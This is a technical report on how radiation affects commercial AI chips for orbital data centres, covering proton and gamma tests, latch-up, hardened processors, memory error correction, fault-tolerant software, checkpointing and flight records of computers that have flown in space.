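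A radio signal takes about 2.7 seconds to reach the Moon and return, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startup Plans Nuclear-Powered Data Centers on the Moon*. This delay would annoy people chatting with an AI model and slow an operator steering a repair robot from Earth. An AI on the Moon could control the robots without the delay, but they would still have to dig out or climb down to each failed part.

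## Irradiation tests of AI chips and the gap to radiation-hardened processors

Engineers measure a chip's response to radiation on the ground, with gamma rays for accumulated dose and with particle beams for single-event effects.

### From a beam to a fault rate

In a gamma test, chips sit near a source such as cobalt-60, and engineers check them every few krad. Gamma rays go straight through packaging, so every part on a board receives a similar dose. In a beam test, a cyclotron fires protons or heavier nuclei at a chip while it runs a program, and a computer outside the beam records wrong answers, hangs and jumps in current. The result is a cross-section:

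σ = *N* / Φ

*N* is the number of faults, and Φ is the number of particles that crossed each square centimetre. Multiplying σ by the number of particles per square centimetre per year in orbit gives the expected faults per year. Particles in orbit have many different energies, so a full prediction requires measuring σ at several energies, multiplying each value by the number of particles near that energy, and adding the results.

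Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took a shortcut by testing Google's Trillium TPU at only one proton beam energy, at which 1 rad corresponds to 7.9 million protons per square centimetre. They expect a dose of 150 rad a year in orbit, or about 1.2 billion protons per square centimetre at that energy. Trillium's cross-section for undetected wrong results was 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ square centimetres, so each chip should produce about nine such results a year.

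This estimate assumes that a rad in orbit comes from as many protons as a rad in the beam. The assumption looks reasonable, because NASA's proton table for the space station's orbit also gives about 1.2 billion protons a year behind 10 mm of aluminium. The estimate leaves out heavy nuclei.

### A data-centre TPU in a proton beam

Google's engineers describe their radiation test of the Trillium chip as the first published for a high-performance AI accelerator. They exposed the chip and its AMD host server to a 67 MeV proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The chip needs cooling to run at full power, so they left the heatsinks on and aimed the beam from below, through the chassis, a second heatsink and the circuit board. The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover the processor and its memory stacks. At its strongest, it delivered 1 krad a minute, which is more than the dose expected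 in six years in orbit.

The high-bandwidth memory was the first part to show irregularities, at 2,000 rad, compared with the 750 rad expected over a five-year mission. The other tests ran correctly up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose any single chip received, and the engineers attributed no permanent failure to dose. At the expected 150 rad a year, a chip would take a century to receive 15,000 rad. In SpaceX's highest approved orbit, where the dose is almost 5,000 rad a year, it would reach 2,000 rad in five months and 15,000 rad in three years.

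Temporary faults were much more common:

| Fault | Dose per event | Events a year at 150 rad |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected wrong result, per TPU | 14 to 20 rad | 7.5 to 10 |
| Memory error beyond correction, per TPU | 44 rad | 3.4 |
| Host crash traced to its memory | 400 rad | 0.4 |
| Host crash traced to its CPU | 450 rad | 0.3 |
| Crash, per TPU | 5,000 rad | 0.03 |

Google puts the chance of a wrong result at about 1 in 3 million for a one-second calculation on one chip. At the same rate, a one-minute task on 64 chips has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong result. Memory errors would interrupt a model spread over 1,000 chips about every two and a half hours. The host computer crashes more than 20 times as often as the TPU, so hardening only the TPU would prevent few restarts.

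The memory error rate is fairly precise because it is based on 203 events. The rate of permanent failures is much less certain because none occurred. When a test equivalent to *n* years produces no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* a year, at 95 per cent confidence. For the chip that received a century's dose, that limit is 3 per cent a year, or up to 30 failed chips a year in a cluster of 1,000. The limit covers only protons and assumes that other chips tolerate radiation as well as the one tested.

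### Why memory and supporting circuits age first

Radiation knocks electrons loose in the silicon dioxide that insulates a transistor. The electrons drift out almost at once, but the positive charges they leave behind move slowly, and some stay trapped near the silicon. These trapped charges attract electrons in the silicon, so current leaks through a transistor that should be off.

The insulation under the gate of a modern transistor is only a nanometre or two thick, and trapped charge escapes from it easily, so processor logic usually tolerates a large dose of radiation. A commercial 28-nanometre modem chip received 170 krad of protons without any loss of performance. Charge still builds up in the thicker insulation between transistors, and in circuits that handle higher voltages, such as regulators and USB ports. High-bandwidth memory is vulnerable in another way, because it stores each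 bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, which a small leak can drain before the next refresh. This probably explains why Trillium's memory was the first part to malfunction.

In *Recent Radiation Test Results on COTS AI Edge Processing ASICs*, Casey, Wyrwas and Austin (2022) describe NASA gamma tests of two small AI chips, Intel's Myriad X and Google's Edge TPU. They irradiated 12 of each, six powered and six unpowered. Three unpowered Intel devices failed at around 20 krad, and all six powered ones failed at about 25 krad. The Edge TPUs failed at 30 krad when powered and 75 krad when unpowered. Every failed device had lost its USB connection, but the accuracy of the AI models had not changed.

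Radiation usually damages a circuit more when it is powered, because the circuit's electric field pulls electrons away before they can recombine with the positive charges. Spare accelerators should therefore degrade more slowly if they stay switched off. The Edge TPUs followed this pattern, but the Intel devices did not.

In *Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson*, Slater, Rutherford and colleagues (2023) report that NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer with a GPU, stopped working at 19 krad in a cobalt-60 test. They expected its regulators and memory to be more sensitive to radiation than its main chip. Even so, the module withstood more than nine times the dose at which Trillium's memory first showed irregularities.

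These tests tend to exaggerate the damage because they deliver decades of dose in minutes, whereas in orbit trapped charge has time to leak away. Some bipolar transistors, however, degrade more when the dose arrives slowly. Coronetti, García Alía and colleagues (2021) note in *Radiation Hardness Assurance Through System-Level Testing* that this effect does not usually appear below 10 krad.

### Jetson modules under protons

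Wyrwas (2019), in *Proton Testing of nVidia Jetson TX2*, exposed two modules to 200 MeV protons at a cancer-treatment centre. The first module hung in each of its ten runs and had to be powered off and on again. The second failed permanently in its first run, after about 60 rad. That dose is far too low to cause ordinary cumulative radiation damage, and Wyrwas had not yet found the cause.

Wyrwas averaged the cross-sections of the individual runs, which gives about 10⁻⁹ square centimetres. The shortest runs dominate that average because each run's cross-section is calculated from a single fault. Dividing the total faults by the total protons per square centimetre gives about half that value. At 1.2 billion protons per square centimetre a year, this means roughly two hangs every three years.

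The two modules together received as many protons as one module would in 17 years in orbit. One permanent failure over that exposure suggests a rate of 6 per cent a year, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 33 per cent. Bargatin and colleagues cite earlier NASA studies in which no commercial GPU failed permanently at doses up to 6 krad. The TX2 failure is a reason not to assume the same of every module.

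A proton test of NVIDIA's Xavier modules found errors in the CPU's caches but none in the GPU. *Proton evaluation of single event effects in the NVIDIA GPU Orin SoM* (2024) later used fault-reporting circuits built into the Orin NX to find which parts of the module had errors, and recorded some in the GPU.

### How one particle can destroy a circuit

Ordinary chips place two opposite types of transistor side by side, and the layers between them form two unintended transistors that feed each other. If a particle leaves enough charge to turn one on, the pair can keep conducting between the power supply and ground until the power goes off. This is called latch-up, and the current can melt the chip's metal tracks within a fraction of a second.

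Latch-up usually needs about a volt or more to sustain itself. The processor core of a modern accelerator runs below that, so latch-up there is unlikely, but the accelerator's input and output circuits and the smaller chips on the board often run at higher voltages. Heat also makes latch-up easier to trigger, so running chips hot to save radiator area increases the risk.

A heavy nucleus can burn out a power transistor in a voltage converter while the transistor is off and blocking the full supply voltage. The nucleus leaves a conducting track through the device, and the resulting surge can turn on an unintended transistor in the silicon, which lets through more and more current until the device melts. The surge can also break down the thin insulation under the gate, which a restart cannot repair.

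Engineers reduce the risk by running power transistors well below their rated voltage. Aviation engineers often use half the rating, but Coronetti and colleagues warn that this may not be enough in space. In a 2022 NASA test, a transistor rated for 100 volts failed at between 45 and 50 volts when heavy ions ruptured its gate. Many AI server boards take about that voltage as input. Other transistor types may do better, but a standard server converter needs its own heavy-ion test before anyone relies on it in orbit.

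### What proton tests miss

The charge a particle leaves depends on its linear energy transfer (LET), the energy it deposits per unit of path, measured in MeV·cm²/mg. A proton's own LET is usually too low to cause latch-up, so protons do most of their harm by hitting silicon nuclei, whose fragments reach an LET of roughly 15. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays reach almost 30. A circuit that latches up only above 20 could therefore pass any ordinary proton test and still burn out in orbit.

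Heavy ions can also cause most of the hangs. Casey and colleagues calculate that they would hang the Intel device once every 12 days and the Edge TPU once every 59 days in interplanetary space or geostationary orbit when the Sun is quiet. Protons would add about 4 per cent to the Intel rate and 2 per cent to the Edge TPU rate. The proton share is larger in low orbit, though the increase is smaller for a dawn-dusk satellite, which crosses the poles.

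Testing a large AI accelerator with heavy nuclei is difficult because most beams penetrate only one or two tenths of a millimetre of silicon. Engineers usually have to remove the package lid and thin the chip, which is hard to combine with a heatsink that must carry away hundreds of watts. Casey and colleagues couldn't open the Edge TPU, so they took it to a laboratory with a more penetrating beam. They opened the Intel device and saw no latch-up at an LET of 49, but some of the ions may not have reached the sensitive layer.

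Beam time is also scarce. *A European high-capacity 100 MeV-per-nucleon heavy-ion facility for electronics irradiation* (2026) proposes a CERN facility that would add about 1,900 hours a year, increasing Europe's current supply by half. Its ions would penetrate much deeper than those of ordinary test beams, so engineers could test more chips inside their packages.

| Device | Particles | Samples | Result |
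|---|---|---|---|
| Trillium TPU | Protons | One chip taken to 15 krad | Memory irregularities from 2 krad; wrong results and crashes |
| Myriad X | Gamma rays | 12 | USB failures from around 20 krad |
| Edge TPU | Gamma rays | 12 | USB failures at 30 krad (powered) and 75 krad (unpowered) |
| Myriad X | Heavy ions | 1 | Hangs; no latch-up seen |
| Edge TPU | Heavy ions | 2 | Hangs; stuck memory bits at an LET of 57; no latch-up |
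| Jetson TX2 | Protons | 2 | Repeated hangs; one permanent failure |
| Jetson AGX Orin | Protons and gamma rays | – | Operation limited to 19 krad |
| Jetson Orin NX | Protons | – | Hangs and GPU errors |
| AMD Radeon E9173 GPU | Heavy ions | 3 | Unstable and slower above 60°C |

There appears to be no published beam test of NVIDIA's H100 or its successors, and no heavy-ion test of any data-centre accelerator. Forethought includes latch-up in its estimate that 9 per cent of computing capacity is lost each year, so that part of the estimate is not based on direct measurement.

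Testing whole boards adds more uncertainty. A fault in one part can upset another, and a proton test of the finished board may not reveal which part started it. Two boards of the same model can also contain chips from different production batches. Coronetti and colleagues note that standards for dose tests recommend at least ten samples of each part because of this variation. They conclude that a pass on one system gives limited confidence about the next.

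### The performance gap

Radiation-hardened processors avoid much of this uncertainty but are far slower. The RAD750, which controls the Perseverance rover and the James Webb Space Telescope, dates from 2001. It carries out about 266 million instructions per second, according to Glitchwire, and uses about 5 watts. Microchip is building the High Performance Spaceflight Computing processor (HPSC) for NASA, with a design goal of up to 100 times the computing capacity of current spaceflight computers. JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) reports that tests show signs of 500 times the performance of today's hardened chips. Wind River's *Why HPSC Is a Big Deal for Space Exploration* (2026) puts the expected gain per watt at more than 100-fold.

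The table applies the 500-fold gain in speed and the 100-fold gain per watt to the RAD750. For the Jetson AGX Orin, it combines NVIDIA's peak speed with the 75-watt maximum in Spectra's *NVIDIA® Jetson™ Orin Edge Devices*. For the larger GPUs, it uses NVIDIA's ratings.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Billion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|
| RAD750, hardened | 0.00027 | 0.05 |
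| HPSC, hardened, in testing | About 0.13 | At least 5 |
| Jetson AGX Orin, commercial | Up to 275 | 3,700 |
| H100, commercial | 1,980 | 2,800 |
| Rubin, commercial | About 50,000 | 28,000 |

The table's figures are in ordinary instructions for the hardened chips, 8-bit operations for the Jetson and H100, and 4-bit operations for Rubin, so they are not exactly comparable. HPSC also has vector units that carry out many small operations with one instruction, so its disadvantage on AI work could be a tenth of what the table shows. Even then, the H100 would do about 50 times as much work per watt.

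Hardening itself causes some of the lag. Designers may store each bit in three copies and take a majority vote, or use larger transistors that a single particle cannot easily upset, but both methods use more chip area and power. The manufacturer can also change the production process, but this limits the choice of factories. ESA's *Microprocessors* describes the LEON2-FT, which has its fault tolerance in the circuit design and does not need a hardened process, although Atmel made one version in such a process.

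The rest of the gap comes mostly from cost and development time. Few customers buy hardened chips, so the cost of designing and testing them is spread over few units. NASA chose Microchip to develop the HPSC processor in 2022 under a $50 million contract. JPL began testing the chip in February 2026, and it still has to qualify for flight. Over the same period, NVIDIA went from the H100 to Rubin.

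A large constellation could change this by creating a market for millions of space chips. Intel's Starfire already narrows the gap. James (2026) reports in *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC* that it can perform up to 75 trillion operations per second. Its CPU uses Intel's advanced 18A process, so space-grade chips do not have to be several generations old. However, "space-grade" does not necessarily mean fully radiation-hardened.

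### Which chips to fly

In low orbit, the total radiation dose gives little reason to harden an accelerator. EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor* gives the rating of Microchip's HPSC processor as 100 krad, enough for more than 600 years at 150 rad a year. The processor's resistance to single particles is more useful than its dose tolerance. Microchip reports no latch-up under specified conditions at a linear energy transfer (LET) of 78 MeV·cm²/mg, far above what an iron nucleus can reach.

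*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* rules out hardened chips for affordable AI computing in orbit because of their price, age and lower performance. The case for commercial chips does not depend on replacing those that fail. Suppose a satellite's H100s started with 50 times as much computing per watt as HPSC chips on the same power budget. If 10 per cent of the working H100s failed each year and the HPSC chips never failed, the H100s would still provide more computing for about 37 years, assuming that failures are independent and the rest of the satellite keeps working.

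The best argument for using some hardened parts is that some failures affect more than the part that failed. If an accelerator fails, only its work is lost, but if the computer that points the solar array fails, the whole satellite can lose power. Starlink satellites already use hardened versions of an STMicroelectronics microcontroller and AMD's Versal chip. Military Embedded Systems' *Hybrid space architectures* recommends separating high-assurance functions from high-performance ones so that a local failure does not spread. *AI Infrastructure in Space* proposes deciding function by function which parts need hardening.

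On an unattended AI satellite, hardened electronics could control pointing, cooling and power, restart accelerators that hang, and cut the current during latch-up. They could not repair a burnt-out converter, so the power transistors need protection too. One hardened power transistor withstood its full 250 volts under heavy ions in NASA's 2022 tests, but failed when the engineers set its gate to more strongly negative voltages. Such parts would add cost and perhaps some power loss, but would not slow the accelerators.

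## Tests of software that tolerates hardware faults

Google's beam test of its Trillium chip implies that each chip in low orbit would produce about nine undetected wrong results and three or four uncorrectable memory errors a year. The test showed no permanent damage from the radiation dose. Software and simple protective circuits can handle most such errors without anyone touching the hardware. These defences work at scales from a single bit of memory to a whole satellite.

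### Correcting memory

An error-correcting code stores a few check bits alongside the data. Take the four data bits 1011. A Hamming code puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word and fills positions 1, 2 and 4 with check bits. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its group even:

- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

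The stored word is 0110011. If a particle flips position 6, checks 2 and 4 fail, and their sum, 6, gives the position to flip back. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, which wrongly points to position 5. An eighth bit prevents this mistake by making the number of ones in the whole word even. One flip makes that number odd and two leave it even, so if checks fail while the number is even, there are two errors. The memory controller then reports an error instead of changing a correct bit. Three flips also make the number odd, so the controller treats them as a single flip and changes the wrong bit.

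Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at 12.5 per cent for ordinary server memory and 6.25 per cent for high-bandwidth memory. Kim and colleagues warn that faults in modern memory often affect 8 to 32 bits at once. Stacked codes can also interfere with each other. In one combination they cite, the code inside the memory chip turns about 45 per cent of double errors into triple errors, and the controller's code then miscorrects about 55 per cent of those, so about a quarter of double errors would become silent errors. Newer designs restrict where a miscorrection can occur.

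Single flips can also accumulate until two share a word. Scrubbing reduces this risk by regularly reading through the memory and correcting errors. *Solar and Galactic Cosmic Rays observed by SOHO* (2015) describes a solar observatory whose recorder checks all of its 134 million words every 29 minutes and normally corrects about one flip a minute. The 29 flips in each pass form 406 pairs, each with a 1 in 134 million chance of sharing a word, so a double error should occur about once in 18 years. If the recorder scrubbed its memory only once a day, there would be almost three double errors a year.

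Scrubbing is less effective during storms. *Space environments variability and its impact on total dose* (2014) shows that the errors left after scrubbing grow with the square of the particle flux. SOHO's counter sometimes overflowed within 15 seconds, which means about 1,000 flips a minute. At that rate, the same calculation gives six double errors an hour. Scrubbing also cannot prevent a single particle from flipping two bits of one word, which *Multiple Cell Upset Partitioning for Simulation of Soft Error Rates* (2017) treats as a separate term in the error rate. Scrubbing more often takes more computing time and power, but not much on an accelerator. An H100 can read its 80 GB of memory in about 24 milliseconds, so a pass every minute would use 0.04 per cent of its memory bandwidth.

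When the error-correcting code cannot fix an error, an A100 or H100 stops the affected program and takes that page of memory out of use (NVIDIA, 2023). At the next reset, the GPU replaces the faulty row with a spare. Each memory bank has eight spare rows, and the whole GPU allows 512 replacements. At Trillium's rate of 3.4 uncorrectable errors a year, 512 replacements would last 150 years if the errors were spread evenly across the banks. According to NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, Blackwell GPUs can also switch to a spare memory channel if one is available. NVIDIA considers a GPU due for return once it has had more than four uncorrectable errors in its on-chip memory. Radiation could push a healthy chip past that limit, so satellites should not use rules written for Earth to decide when to retire a chip.

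### Restarting a chip and cutting its power

A watchdog is a timer that a working computer keeps resetting. If the computer hangs, the timer runs out and triggers a restart. The restart has to be fully automatic, as NASA's FUSE telescope showed. Sahnow's *On-Orbit Performance of the Far Ultraviolet Spectroscopic Explorer (FUSE) Satellite* reports that particles corrupted the code in each detector's memory about every three days, and the flight computer reloaded it. About once a month, a particle hit made a detector reboot and switch off its high voltage. Staff then had to raise the voltage by command from the ground, losing a day of data each time, until they began to automate the procedure.

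Latch-up needs a faster response than a watchdog can give. A sensor on the power line can cut the supply when the current jumps, but the jump is hard to detect in an accelerator. A 1.8 kW GPU running at just under a volt draws around 2,000 amps, and its normal load swings by far more than the few amps that a small latched circuit might add. Designers therefore need separate current limits on the low-power supply lines, which feed the circuits most prone to latch-up.

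Turyshev orders the responses from smallest to largest. The chip first corrects the error, retries or resets. If that fails, software moves the work elsewhere and cuts power to the 5 kW module. The next step is to isolate the whole 100 kW satellite and bring in a reserve, and the last is to drop less important work across the cluster.

### Which errors change an answer

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that triggers no alarm. Researchers study its effects by fault injection, flipping bits on purpose while a model runs and comparing the output with that of a clean run. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. Most models store numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation in which the low bits hold the last digits and the exponent bits set the size. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which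 flipping the top exponent bit turned roughly 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the registers of an A100 while it ran six language models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters. One flip crashed the program or changed the output in 21.7 per cent of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6 per cent. Independent flips would give 1 − 0.783⁸, or 86 per cent, so the flips seem to act independently. Flips in the low bits crashed about 17 per cent of runs but silently changed the output in fewer than 1 per cent, compared with up to 24 per cent for flips in the top exponent bit. Most crashes came from corrupted memory addresses.

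Google's beam test produced the opposite balance, with hundreds of wrong results for every TPU crash. One likely reason is that the count included numerical errors too small to change a word. Address calculation is also a smaller share of a TPU's work than of a GPU's.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single bit flips into three models of 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters and measured the effect on their answers in 13 tasks. Average accuracy fell by at most about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 points on mathematics and programming. Flips that occurred while the model produced its first token did the most harm to multiple-choice answers, because that token is usually the answer. In long answers, a flipped bit in a weight does more harm than a single miscalculation, because it distorts every later token until the computer reloads the model.

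If each of the nine wrong results a Trillium chip produces per year were as likely to spoil an answer as one of these flips, the chip would spoil about one answer every two years. Real faults can corrupt many values at once, but even a hundred times as many spoiled answers would be negligible compared with a model's ordinary mistakes.

Recovery in these tests also depended on the number format. 8-bit integers recovered best and bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, recovered worst. Flipping bfloat16's top exponent bit can multiply a value by 2¹²⁸, compared with 2¹⁶ in the older float16. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) still reported catastrophic failures in an 8-bit integer model. It flipped 3 in every 10,000 weight bits of a small model, and 26 of 500 trials failed catastrophically. A single bit flip could reproduce some of these failures.

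Huang and colleagues switched one type of layer to 8-bit integers. On a science quiz, accuracy with faults rose from 81.8 to 83.0 per cent, but accuracy without faults fell from 85.2 to 84.4 per cent. Since almost every answer in orbit would be free of faults, the switch would lower overall accuracy.

### Repeating a calculation

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* that comparing two runs of a calculation, or taking a majority vote among three, takes two or three times the computing. At Google's error rate, a ten-minute job on 64 chips has about a 1.1 per cent chance of a wrong result, so software that adds a third run only when the first two disagree averages about 2.02 runs instead of three. The runs must add numbers in the same order, or harmless rounding differences will look like faults. They should also use different chips, because a permanently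 damaged chip can repeat its error.

For language models, repeating only part of the computation can take much less computation than repeating all of it. Huang and colleagues repeated only the generation of the first token. This check caught 82 per cent of the faults that harmed accuracy, and it delayed the first token by 3.4 per cent.

*SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, repeats every operation in training to check for hardware faults. This added 3 to 14 per cent to training time in tests on up to 32 H200 GPUs. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later, so SpareTrain uses that second calculation as a check. It runs the remaining repeats when the GPU would otherwise be idle. On a satellite with a fixed power supply, the overhead could be higher, because a GPU uses more energy when working than when idle.

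### Checksums in matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication makes up most of a language model's work, and it has a cheap built-in test. Take this product:

- *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- *W* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- *Y* = *AW* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50)

The columns of *A* add up to (4, 6). Multiplying that by *W* gives (62, 72), which must equal the column sums of *Y*. If a fault turns the 50 in *Y* into 54, the second column adds up to 76, which is 4 too high. The rows of *W* add up to (11, 15), and multiplying *A* by that gives (41, 93), which must equal the row sums of *Y*. The second row of the faulty *Y* adds up to 97, which is also 4 too high. The error is therefore in the second row and second column, and subtracting 4 from that entry corrects it.

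For matrices 4,096 numbers wide, the column check adds about 0.05 per cent to the arithmetic. When a model serves one user at a time, however, *A* has a single row, so the column check repeats the whole multiplication. The row check still adds little arithmetic, because the weights in *W* do not change and the computer can store their sums in advance. It also catches a bit flip that corrupts a weight after the sums are computed, whereas the column check misses the error because it uses the same wrong weight on both sides of the comparison. With either check, the software has to ignore small mismatches, because rounding can cause them.

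Checking calculations for errors is difficult in practice because it adds memory traffic, which already limits the speed of language models, and requires rewriting many GPU programs. Huang and colleagues estimate that checking only the most vulnerable layers, which account for about 31 per cent of the multiplication work, would prevent 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy loss.

### Training and silent corruption in large fleets

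A calculation error usually affects only one answer when a model is answering questions, but during training it can enter the weights and affect every later step. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that faults in the part of the model that decides which earlier words to attend to barely changed the training loss at first but left the most damage at the end. Repeating that part's calculations and monitoring the rest added 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, instead recompute the latest training step when a weight update looks suspicious, which worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

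A damaged chip that keeps making errors is harder to handle. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated such chips in 7,664 complete training runs of two small models. Depending on the number format, 57 to 76 per cent of the runs ended with normal prediction quality. Faults in up to 1 per cent of training steps had no measurable effect on prediction quality, although some models that scored normally on this measure did worse on later tests. With 8-bit floating point, 42 per cent of the smaller model's runs crashed but only 0.5 per cent silently got worse. With float16, 17 per cent crashed and 11 per cent silently got worse. An unattended system might do better with the format that crashes more often, because a crash at least triggers a restart.

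Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in the circuits of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. About half of the silently corrupted values became zero, and most of the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. Only about 1 per cent were infinities or impossible values, which many training programs check for.

Silent corruption also happens on Earth. Meta counted six interruptions from it in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini (both cited by Tyagi and colleagues). Meta's figure is equivalent to about one per 400 GPU-years. Trillium's predicted rate in orbit is about 3,500 times higher, although Meta counted only the cases that stopped the job and that its staff could trace. On Earth, a major source is defective or ageing chips, which operators can remove. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma,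 Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on faulty machines that a cloud company had withdrawn. Most errors were small, but the models ended up with different weights than they would have on healthy machines, and the loss sometimes spiked. In orbit, most errors would come from particles hitting healthy chips at random, which makes repeating the calculation more effective.

### How often to save

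A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state, from which a crashed job can restart. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a crash. If saving takes a time δ, the cluster fails λ times per unit of time, and the software saves every τ, the lost share of time is:

loss = δ/τ + λτ/2

The second term assumes that a crash comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest where its derivative, −δ/τ² + λ/2, is zero:

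τ = √(2δ/λ), which gives a loss of √(2δλ)

Uncorrectable memory errors would interrupt a job running on 1,000 Trillium chips in orbit about every 9,000 seconds. If saving a checkpoint takes 30 seconds, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 30 × 9,000) = 735 seconds, or about 12 minutes, and 8 per cent of computing time is lost to saving checkpoints and repeating work. If the chips instead copy their state to a neighbour's memory in 3 seconds, the interval falls to about 4 minutes and the loss to 2.6 per cent. These losses exclude the time to restart. The software should also keep some older checkpoints, because the latest may contain a silent error.

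The loss grows with the square root of the number of chips. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a projection that a cluster of 131,072 GPUs on Earth would have a failure every 0.23 hours. About 11,000 Trillium chips in orbit would reach the same rate from memory errors alone. If each checkpoint takes 30 seconds to save, the formula gives a 27 per cent loss at that rate. *SPARe* (2026) tested harsher conditions, in which checkpointing alone completed only a few training steps in the time other methods needed to finish. Giving each share of the work to three groups of machines kept training going but used about three times the computing. SPARe's own method cut the total time further.

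Faster restarts also help. Kim and colleagues measured an 88-second recovery on 64 GPUs, including 53 seconds of repeated work. Their system, which works only if the hardware survives, keeps the training state in memory when the program crashes and recovers 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpointing systems they tested. Restarting on the same machines fixed 23 per cent of failures in one set of large training jobs and could fix 73 per cent of those in another study. The share could be higher in orbit, where radiation adds many temporary faults.

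### Moving work off dead hardware

When a machine fails permanently, software can give its work to another. In *MeCeFO* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025), a neighbouring machine takes over and reduces its workload by skipping and approximating parts of the calculation. Frequent failures slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by only about 4 per cent. The alternative is to keep spares. Meta uses the model in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact On Large Training Jobs* to choose how many GPUs to group together and how many to hold in reserve.

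NVIDIA's planned 72-GPU computer for SpaceX could, for example, run a model on 64 GPUs and keep eight switched off as spares, leaving 11 per cent of its capacity unused at launch. At a failure rate of 5 per cent a year, the spares would last about two and a half years, assuming that GPUs do not fail while switched off.

| Defence | Extra memory or hardware | Lost speed | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|
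| Error-correcting code | 6.25% to 12.5% more memory | Little | Little |
| Scrubbing every minute | None | About 0.04% | Very little |
| Watchdog and power cut-off | A few small circuits | Minutes per restart | Very little |
| Two runs, with a third if they differ | None if run in turn | About half | About double |
| Three runs with a vote | None if run in turn | Two thirds | Triple |
| Column checksums, wide matrices | Very little | About 0.05% of the arithmetic, more in practice | Little |
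| Checkpoints, 1,000 chips, 30 seconds each | At least one copy of the training state | 8% | About 8% |
| Eight spare GPUs in 72 | 11% of the GPUs | None beyond the idle GPUs | Little while they are off |

None of these methods repairs a failed accelerator. After the ninth failure in the 72-GPU example, 63 GPUs remain, too few for the model's 64-way split. Software can divide the model differently, compress it or use GPUs on another satellite, but total computing capacity still falls with each failure. Forethought estimates that operators might need about 38 per cent more solar panels, racks, cooling and other supporting hardware over five years because nobody can replace failed chips.

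## What flown computers and long-lived spacecraft show

Beam tests and fault-injection experiments don't cover launch vibration, years of heating and cooling, or builders' mistakes. Flight records do, but commercial computers have run in space for a few years at most. The spacecraft that lasted for decades had simple, sturdy electronics and used very little power.

### Commercial computers that have flown

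HPE has tested ordinary servers on the International Space Station. Its first Spaceborne Computer had two servers in a water-cooled enclosure, according to Blocks and Files. Fernandez (2023) reports in *Storage in Space Enables and Accelerates Edge of the Edge Computing* that it flew for 1.8 years from August 2017 and successfully completed all 53,936 of its experiments. It crossed the high-radiation region over the South Atlantic 6,879 times.

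The drives did worse than the processors. Nine of the computer's 20 solid-state drives reportedly failed in 1.8 years. At a constant rate, that is 28 per cent of the working drives each year. ServeTheHome also lists flash storage among the mission's problems. The total radiation dose is very unlikely to be the cause of the failures, because dosimeters inside the station record only about 10 rad a year. Fernandez's slides mention a completed analysis of the drives but don't give its findings.

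The servers also had the station's cabin air, cooling water and crew. Spaceborne Computer-2 arrived in February 2021, and astronauts installed it that April. HPE sent it up again in January 2024 with 16 new drives (HPE, 2024), which an unserviced satellite could not receive.

Starcloud-1 is closer to what companies now plan, because it has no crew. The 60 kg satellite reached orbit on 2 November 2025, and its entry in SatNOGS's public satellite database, *STARCLOUD-1*, lists it as operational. Its H100 has run Google's Gemma language model and trained a very small model on the works of Shakespeare. The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres* reports that it also processes radar images for Capella Space, and that another GPU, an NVIDIA A6000, failed during launch.

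Starcloud's own page about the mission lists its achievements but gives no operating hours, memory errors or restarts. Even a perfect record from a single chip would be weak evidence of reliability, because a chip with a 90 per cent chance of failing within a year would still survive 13 months about one time in twelve. Philip Johnston, the company's chief executive, says the H100 is probably not the best chip for space. His engineers are working on where to put shielding and how to strengthen the hardware for launch, according to Payload. Dina (2026) reports in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* that the company has booked launches in 2027 for two 8 kW satellites, which should provide better evidence.

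Smaller AI computers are more common in orbit. Kepler Communications, a Canadian company, launched ten relay satellites in January 2026, reportedly with about 40 of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin modules. China's Three-Body constellation, which began with 12 satellites in May 2025, has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model, according to Forethought. Neither operator appears to have published failure counts. Kepler's would be useful because, if all 40 modules had survived for 11 months, the annual failure rate would be below about 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

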